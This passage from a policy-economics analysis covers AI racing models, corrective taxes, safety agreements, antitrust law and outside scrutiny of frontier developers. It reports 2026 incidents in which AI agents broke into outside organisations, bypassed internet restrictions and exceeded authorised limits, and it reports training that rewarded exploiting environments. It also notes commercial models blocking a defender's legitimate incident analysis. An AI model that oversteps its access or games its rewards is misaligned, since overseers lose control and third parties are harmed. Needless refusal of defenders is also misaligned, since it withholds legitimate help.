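The results are much less dramatic when the starting risk is lower. At a starting risk of 25 percent, three laboratories face a hurdle of 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ would make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, because the interest rate and their disregard for each other's losses would already make them go faster. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent.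 His figure should be higher than theirs, since it is conditional on a rapid takeoff that nobody slows down.

The result also depends on how the hazard changes when a laboratory joins. In the main version, the total hazard at a given speed stays the same, so each laboratory's share shrinks as more join. In another version, each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each laboratory races hardest when there are three. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk still rises with each additional laboratory, mainly for the same reason as in the earlier example with a fixed harm per training run.

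Losing fast followers might even intensify the race. If followers mostly take away the extra profit from being first, they reduce the prize, and a flat fee that drove them out would give the leaders more to race for without reducing their number. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, three laboratories would use about 8 percent of their computing power for research, and the risk would be 49 percent.

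### What a corrective tax does to the race

A tax can also slow the race without driving any laboratory out. Gan calculates how three laboratories would behave if each had to count all the hazard its research adds, including the losses to its rivals. A corrective tax equal to those losses would make them do so. The hurdle would become r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 percent a month. The laboratories would use about 3 percent of their computing power for research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent.

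With such a tax, the same formula gives a hurdle of 2.5 percent for two laboratories and 2.7 percent for four, so the number of laboratories would hardly affect their speed. Without the tax, the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent for two laboratories to 10.6 percent for four, partly because each laboratory ignores more of the hazard as the number grows. A government therefore gains less from having fewer developers when a tax makes them pay for more of the risk they create.

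This calculation assumes that the government can measure the hazard. It also counts only losses to the laboratories, so a tax that covered harm to the public would slow them further. A tax on training compute would be a cruder substitute, but it would still make moving quickly more expensive.

Making three laboratories each use 25 percent of their computing power for safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as if one of them left. The effect is limited because safety research makes moving fast less dangerous, so the laboratories would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power.

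Gan finds that the laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were, if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead of the others, so there would be no contest to win. And because each laboratory's research would speed up the whole industry, each would weigh the full hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner.

Current practice is far from this, since the leading developers keep their methods secret. Delaying publication would bring back part of the contest, and foreign rivals could also use the findings. The hazard in Gan's model is loss of control over an AI system, so the result doesn't account for how criminals or hostile governments might use published methods.

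### How developers behaved in 2026

The events of 2026 show whether developers weigh safety against their position relative to rivals, as most of these models assume. But the number of frontier developers hardly changed that year, so the events cannot show whether fewer developers would race less.

Anthropic's policy change fits the models well. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would not help anyone if other companies kept going.

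A rule that lets a company be cautious only when it has a lead is close to the formula in which the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second-best team. But Kaplan's argument goes further than Gan's model supports. In that model, if one of three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is a large reduction, though only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

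When one laboratory slows down, whether its rivals do the same also depends on how many laboratories there are. For small changes near an even race among N laboratories, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. With two laboratories, the prize is always large enough for rivals to slow down. With three, it must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. A single cautious developer is therefore more likely to slow the others when there are few of them.

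OpenAI's conduct fits the models less well. In July 2026, it found that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

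OpenAI did all this when Anthropic was only two points behind it on Epoch AI's index. A developer that cared only about staying ahead would not have stopped. But for two reasons, these events are weaker evidence against the models than they seem.

OpenAI bore part of the harm itself. When an AI system attacks another company, its developer can face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, whatever its rivals do. The racing models cover only a catastrophe that hurts everyone, so they leave out accidents that mostly hurt the company responsible. A developer might respond firmly to those accidents and still take too much risk of causing a shared disaster.

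With Gan's numbers, a short pause also has little effect on a laboratory's chance of winning. Against two equal rivals, a two-week delay reduces it from 33.3 to 32.5 percent, and a three-month delay reduces it to 28.5 percent. A two-week pause is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

### Competing for cautious customers

Competition can also give companies a reason to be safer, if customers avoid products that make harmful mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build services on one developer's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each firm loses money from mistakes and can reduce them by training the model further on its own data. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise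 their combined profit.

The reason is business stealing, the same effect that can bring too many firms into a market. In the earlier example of five identical firms, suppose one firm reduces the cost of accidents by 1 for each unit it sells. Its profit rises by 17.4, but its four rivals lose 13.2 between them. The firm will therefore pay up to 17.4 for an improvement that raises the industry's total profit by only about 4.

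Adding firms does not necessarily make each one safer. Larger firms can spread the cost of safety work over more sales, which favours having fewer firms. A monopolist in the same market would sell 30 units instead of 10 and gain about 30 from the same improvement.

Tsoy also finds that the developer at the top of the chain may invest too little in safety, because it cannot charge its customers for everything they gain from a safer AI model. His main model has only one such developer, so the competition is among its customers rather than between frontier laboratories. In practice, several developers compete for business customers, and a reputation for reliability probably helps them win contracts.

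But Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. Companies pay for an AI system that does not embarrass them or leak their data. They have much less reason to pay more for a model whose training was less likely to cause a disaster, since most of the benefit would go to people other than its customers.

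## Whether fewer developers can agree on safety more easily

In most models of AI races, each developer chooses its own speed, and developers race less when there are fewer of them because each bears more of the risk. Under an agreement, each developer has to go slower than it would choose on its own and trust its rivals to do the same. Economists have studied this problem mainly in cartels, where firms agree to keep prices high, and their basic result is that small groups can keep to an agreement more easily.

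### Why small numbers help

Suppose N equal firms keep an agreement that earns them a joint prize of π in every period, which they share equally. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole prize once. The others then stop cooperating, and nobody earns anything from then on. Let δ be the weight on the future, meaning the value today of a dollar due one period later. Keeping the agreement is worth π/N now, δπ/N next period, δ²π/N after that and so on, which adds up to π/[N(1 − δ)]. Breaking it is worth π. Firms therefore keep it if

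π/[N(1 − δ)] ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

For a safety agreement to hold, two firms must give future prizes a weight of at least 0.5, three firms 0.67, and ten firms 0.9. A cheater gains the whole prize however many firms there are, but gives up a smaller share of future prizes when there are more firms.

A period here is the time the other firms take to notice a breach and respond. If investors require a 20 percent annual return, a dollar due in 3.8 years is worth 50 cents today, so two firms could keep an agreement even if noticing a breach and responding took almost four years. Ten firms would have to notice and respond within seven months.

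| Number of firms | Lowest weight on the future | Longest time to notice and respond | Lowest weight if a breach has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.8 years | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.2 years | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.2 years | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7 months | 0.89 |

The last column assumes that a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's profits, including what the cheater had just gained. If a catastrophe has probability p, breaking the agreement is worth (1 − p)π, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/[N(1 − p)]. The shared danger makes an agreement only a little easier to keep, because the cheater counts only its own losses. If firms cared nothing about future prizes, p would have to reach 50 percent with two firms and 90 percent with ten for fear of catastrophe alone to sustain the agreement.

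The condition also assumes that firms compete for a new prize in every period. If the first developer to build a sufficiently capable system wins the market permanently, it has no future cooperation to lose, so even two firms could not enforce an agreement by threatening to end it.

### When two firms slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

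Suppose safety work can keep up with half of top speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead of it the leader gets. Developing at top speed raises a firm's profit by 40 percent a year, and a rival's doing so lowers it by 30 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep to the pace of safety work, profits grow by 5 percent. The outcome then depends on the yearly risk of disaster when the leader is ahead of safety work:

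- Below 5 percent, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk costs them.
- Between 5 and 20 percent, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of growth.
- Above 20 percent, constant racing cannot last, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps going.

An agreement is most useful in the middle range, where each firm can keep the other at the slower pace by threatening to race permanently if the other speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

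This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and developers normally see only what their rivals release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay a firm can race unseen, and it keeps the lead it gains even after its rival responds. If investors want an annual return of 20 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that, at a risk of 10 percent, the two firms in the example could keep to the slower pace only if the delay were under about 28 months. At a risk of 6 percent, the limit is about five months.

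Developers have important models that outsiders cannot see. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in July's Hugging Face incident were running an internal OpenAI research model. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal such work, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. But firms may still race however short the delay is, so openness alone doesn't guarantee restraint. Their model also has only two firms, so it can't show how much harder restraint would be with five.

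In the model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the public's losses, which is the purpose of a corrective tax. In the example, a tax on risk equal to each firm's own expected loss would halve both thresholds, to 2.5 and 10 percent. The firms could then settle on the slower pace at risk levels where they would otherwise always race.

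### Inspecting a few developers

A government also has less work enforcing an agreement, or its own rules, when there are few developers. If developers check one another directly, four developers form six pairs and ten form 45. A single inspector needs one team per developer, but each team has to understand a large and secretive company well enough to notice what the company leaves out. Qualified people are scarce, so it is easier to staff five good teams than fifty.

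Inspection, like a compulsory audit, can reduce the number of developers if it costs every company about the same. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which is about half a percent of Anthropic's annual computing spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate but more than MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. A rule that made every developer host evaluators at that price would therefore be a heavy burden for followers.

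### What a small group has agreed

The leading American developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes its work (Felstead, 2025). The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and, since March 2025, a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, about which very little is public. Neither the fund nor the arrangement limits what members may build.

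OpenAI and Anthropic went somewhat further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason.

Calls for a pause have mostly failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, asked all laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

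*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that companies first give permanent outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

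Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the call, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* says he argued that companies already have strong reasons to fix unsafe models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

A company can promise to admit evaluators and keep that promise whatever its rivals do, but a limit on development speed is worth accepting only if they accept it too. The September pledges did not include such a limit. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation.

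The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, has the same gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast laboratories develop AI. In his model, it would not slow the race, although audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

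All five of the largest American developers signed, so a small group could evidently agree on something within weeks of the first call. But the accord is weak evidence about whether such a group could agree on the pace of development, because President Trump had rejected a slowdown and the companies' lawyers had reason to worry about competition law.

### Developers outside the agreements

The number that matters in the cartel condition includes both the companies that sign and anyone else who could reach the frontier while the signatories hold back. If the leaders halved their usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the mostly Chinese developers of open-weight models kept up their own pace, the 8-point gap between them would close in about 14 months.

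That is probably too pessimistic, because followers depend on copying the leaders and would have less to copy. Still, followers can catch up more easily when the leaders slow down. An agreement that lasts several years would have to add companies as they caught up, or else loosen its terms.

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he combines it with controls on chip exports and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would help keep the group small, but they make Chinese participation less likely. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

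Agreements among developers also don't cover what other people do with open-weight models. An evaluator inside a company can check what the company trains and what safeguards it adds before release, but once the model can be downloaded, anyone can train it further or remove the safeguards.

### Agreeing on the wrong things

The conditions that help firms agree on safety also help them agree on prices. In the earlier example of five identical firms, each earned 100 before its fixed cost. If the five acted as a single firm, they would cut output from 50 to 30, raise the price from 50 to 70, and earn 180 each. The harm from use would fall by 40 percent, but a harm of 3 per unit is far too small to justify a price rise of 20.

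Firms can also agree to be less safe. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could similarly agree on a safety standard they all already meet, to avoid the cost of competing to exceed it.

Even an agreement about speed would serve the companies' interests first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profits grow fast enough, the two firms can both do better by taking turns developing ahead of safety work than by keeping pace with it. Each tolerates the other's risk in exchange for its own turn. With the figures in the example, this is possible throughout the middle range. The public would still face a risk it had not accepted, even though the firms were cooperating.

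A shared standard can also exclude rivals. *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026), a critical newsletter from AI Central, argues that a company that helps set the threshold for releasing a type of model gains influence over when competitors may release theirs. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

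Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are seeking barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The economics supports part of his suspicion, because a rule that keeps newcomers out makes every agreement among the remaining firms easier to keep, including one on prices. A corrective tax that reduces the number of developers has the same effect. A government that chose such a tax partly to make safety agreements easier would need to watch prices more closely afterwards.

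### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead argues that a court could well treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. In his papers, he assesses four designs for a pause proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

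| Design | What happens | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails safety tests | High; a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, whose findings about one company also stop work at the others | Intermediate |
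| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | None |

A plaintiff would use the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, as evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety justification may not help. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. A promise of leniency from the federal government would not remove the legal risk, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

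A voluntary pause is more promising when there are few developers. Felstead expects a company that pauses alone to achieve little, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms restrain each other without an agreement because each can see the other's pace and respond to it. Felstead notes that courts have not treated this kind of tacit coordination as a conspiracy. If each developer independently published its evaluators' findings, a small group might be able to slow down lawfully, though this would be much harder for ten developers.

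Some lawyers think Felstead's worry is exaggerated. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that existing doctrine protects them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) reports that officials from both recent administrations have said safety cooperation needs no special exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

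Much of this disagreement depends on what the companies want to discuss. Exchanging test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour is probably lawful already. Mondaq observes that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the usual model for such cooperation, does not settle whether companies may also agree on the pace of development. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

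The government had begun to reconsider its guidance before that request. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement, and according to the law firm Pillsbury they later extended the deadline to 21 May. In one reply, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), a former FTC general counsel recommends protecting joint safety testing and technical standards, but not "naked" agreements on price or output. An agreement meant mainly to slow development would probably remain unprotected.

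Concentration can also work against cooperation. Under the old guidelines, a collaboration was presumed lawful if its members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. With five frontier developers, two could do research together and leave three rivals. With four, the same two would leave only two rivals and could not rely on that presumption. A tax that reduced the number from five to four would therefore make an agreement harder to defend in court, even though it would make the agreement easier to keep.

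Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which keeps courts from treating joint research ventures as automatically illegal under antitrust law but does not cover agreements to limit output. The amendment would let developers agree to pause in response to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, but considers it unlikely in the near term. A corrective tax would also avoid the antitrust problem, because each developer would respond to it on its own and there would be no agreement for a court to examine.

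## Whether fewer developers face less scrutiny

A smaller industry has fewer people who could notice when a developer is careless. Rival companies, customers, employees, outside researchers and regulators can all act as checks. Losing one developer out of five weakens most of these checks only slightly, but losing the last rival would end several of them.

### Comparison and testing by rivals

If a regulator oversees only one company and that company has three serious accidents in a year, the regulator can't easily tell whether the company was careless or the technology is hard to control. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a solution to a similar problem with regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs. Under his scheme, the regulator bases the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms, so a firm that cuts its own costs keeps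 the saving. The method also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe.

A government could compare AI developers' accident records in the same way. Suppose a record depends on the developer's care, on how hard that year's models are to control, and on luck, which varies independently and by the same amount for each developer. Subtracting the average record of the other developers removes the effect of how hard the models are to control but adds some of the others' luck. With N developers, the margin of error is √(N/(N − 1)) times what it would be if the government knew exactly how hard the models were to control. That factor is 1.12 with five developers, 1.15 with four and 1.41 with two. Going from five developers to four therefore hardly changes the margin of error, but a single developer has no others to be compared with. The method also fails if all developers are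 equally careless, because each one then looks normal.

Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in June and July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic put four OpenAI models and two of its own through simulated high-stakes situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI (2025) published its results on Anthropic's models the same day.

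Bowman and colleagues argue that designing such tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all. If each rival had an independent 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 76 percent with four rivals, 66 percent with three and 30 percent with one. Real developers use similar methods, so extra rivals probably add less than this.

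Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies also tested only public models, so the same exercise a year later would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Customers and employees who can leave

Customers benefit from having several suppliers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI systems to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own computers. A flat licence fee that drove out fast followers could remove this option even if every frontier developer stayed.

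But the same freedom to switch models also benefits whichever developer refuses the fewest requests. Hugging Face had a good reason to want help with attack code, but a criminal could also switch models to get it. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Employees often know about a problem before anyone outside does. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Employees have more influence if they can take their skills elsewhere. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

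One rival is enough to make such a move possible, provided the two companies have not agreed to avoid hiring each other's staff. With only one frontier developer, a researcher who spoke out might have to give up frontier work. Legal protection also matters, however many developers there are. OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company, until press reports in 2024 led it to change them.

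### Outside researchers and regulators

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law criticized the arrangement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). He said the groups worked unpaid, lacked some of the relevant files, and relied on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. He fears that only people with access to large amounts of computing power will be able to hold developers to account.

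Having more developers solves only part of this problem. A research group that loses one company's support after a critical report can still study other companies' models. But Anthropic can't give anyone access to OpenAI's files; OpenAI has to do that, either voluntarily or because a government orders it to.

A regulator that oversees one developer similarly depends on that company for most of its information and many of its potential recruits, which makes regulatory capture more likely. If it oversees several, it can check one company's claim that a precaution is impractical against what the others do.

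The regulator also needs a legal right to ask for information. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The duty may therefore not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena, and 15 states had earlier told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

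### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from four developers broke into outside organisations or tried to, mostly during safety tests. The table shows who noticed each incident and how it became public. Most of the dates come from the Associated Press. According to Anadolu Agency, the break-ins by Anthropic's agents dated back to April.

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who made it public | Delay | Part played by rival developers |
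|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 | None in the discovery |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Anthropic, reviewing over 141,000 test runs | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 4 months | OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the review |
| Anthropic: fake identities used to try to plant malware, summer | AISI, which was testing the model | AISI, 5 August | Unclear | None apparent |
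| Meta: one company | Unclear | The news site The Information, then Meta, by 5 August | Unclear | Anthropic had disclosed the same fault a week earlier |
| Google: three companies, May | Unclear | Google, 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* | About 4 months | None apparent |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 14 weeks | None apparent |
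| OpenAI: US government websites | OpenAI, and the research lab Transluce for one failed hack | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September | Unclear | None apparent |
| Possibly OpenAI: failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Transluce, 28 September | 4 months | None apparent |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, but only because the victim found it. The Next Web reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the open internet in late May, eight weeks before the public announcement. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue.

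OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By then, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it had already contacted Hugging Face about the published attack without realising that its own models were responsible. It realised this on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that nobody stopped the models until they had apparently spent several days operating on the open internet.

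The victim, the companies themselves, a state testing body and a research lab discovered these incidents, and journalists revealed two of them. No rival developer discovered any. Most of these groups would still exist if the industry lost a developer. Rivals are also unlikely to notice what happens inside each other's tests.

Rivalry may have played a larger part in disclosure. Anthropic published its review nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and admitting to a problem is easier when a competitor has just done so. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives also pressed OpenAI for a fuller account. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August, although it might have done so anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that some matters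 were still undisclosed then.

Google's case shows how weak such pressure can be. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the tests in which Google's model broke into three companies, and also ran Meta's tests. Irregular's spokesperson linked Meta's case to the fault Anthropic had disclosed. Google still did not confirm its own incidents until seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, when a newspaper asked.

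Having several developers made the causes of the incidents easier to understand, because outsiders could more easily tell which problems were specific to one company. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments wrongly connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. OpenAI was still finding more cases in the autumn and had notified more than 100 organisations.

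Rivalry may also have helped cause the accidents, for instance by making staff reluctant to stop a test, but there is little public evidence of this. The Next Web reports that a more direct cause was OpenAI's training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

### Whether a small developer can pay for the harm it causes

Liability for accidents is another check on developers, and it may work better with a few large companies. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a "judgment-proof" firm, one that could cause more harm than its assets would cover, takes too little care because it can lose only those assets.

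Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of an accident costing others $10 billion. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm. A company worth $500 billion would have to pay the full damages, so it saves $100 million on average and takes the precaution. A start-up worth $2 billion could lose at most that amount. The precaution would save it only $20 million on average, so it skips it.

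The large company's advantage disappears if the accident is big enough. A company worth $500 billion could pay only half a percent of the damage from the $100 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example of four developers. Liability therefore favours large developers mainly for accidents that would bankrupt a small company but not a big one.

A corrective tax avoids this problem if the government collects it before any accident happens. Compulsory insurance is another possibility. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and leads to a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the insured companies. Trout, who is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects insurers to reduce accidents if they monitor their customers and price each one's risk separately. But a premium adds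 to an entrant's costs much as a tax does, and a single insurer's mistakes would affect every developer it covered.

### When competition corrupts the checking

Competition can also make the people who check a product less honest. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. An inspector who passes a polluting car pleases its owner, who may come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and other licensed facilities from 2007 to 2010.

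Garages can't compete on the price of a test because the state sets it. Bennett and colleagues counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one, which averaged 1.6, and tested whether garages with more neighbours passed more cars. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year.

About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, enough to pass about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth competitor.

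Crowded areas might differ in other ways, but three further results point to cheating:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, by 0.254 points per competitor. It had almost no effect on newer cars.
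- Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Each nearby competitor raised the pass rates of new garages about four times as much as those of established ones. Bennett and colleagues therefore describe entrants as leading a race to the bottom. But a new garage with no competitors nearby had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. On these estimates, new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors within 0.2 miles, far more than the average.

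In AI, the closest equivalent of a garage that inspects its customers' cars is an outside evaluator that a developer chooses and pays. If many evaluators compete for a handful of developers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Having fewer developers would increase this risk, because each evaluator would depend more on each client. A government could avoid the problem by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

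The study applies to developers themselves when customers want something harmful, such as a model with weaker safeguards. Theory suggests the effect depends on the kind of competition. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A developer with a reputation for caution might find such a niche among business customers.

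### The dangers of very few developers

An industry with fewer companies can influence politicians more easily. Suppose weakening a safety law would be worth $10 billion to AI developers, and a campaign against the law costs $2 billion. If there were ten equal developers, each would gain $1 billion, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If there were three, each would gain $3.3 billion and might pay for it alone. Legislators would also hear from fewer dissenting experts within the industry. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, legislators had a frontier developer's word that the law was workable.

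With fewer developers, a government may also become unable to let one fail. If a regulator orders one of five equal developers to stop for a month, the other four can serve its customers if each handles 25 percent more work. With three developers, the other two would each have to handle 50 percent more, and with two, the other would have to double its output. Chips are scarce, so a threat to suspend a company becomes less believable as the number of developers falls. A company that expects a government rescue also has less to lose from an accident. Trout lists this expectation among the reasons firms take too little care.

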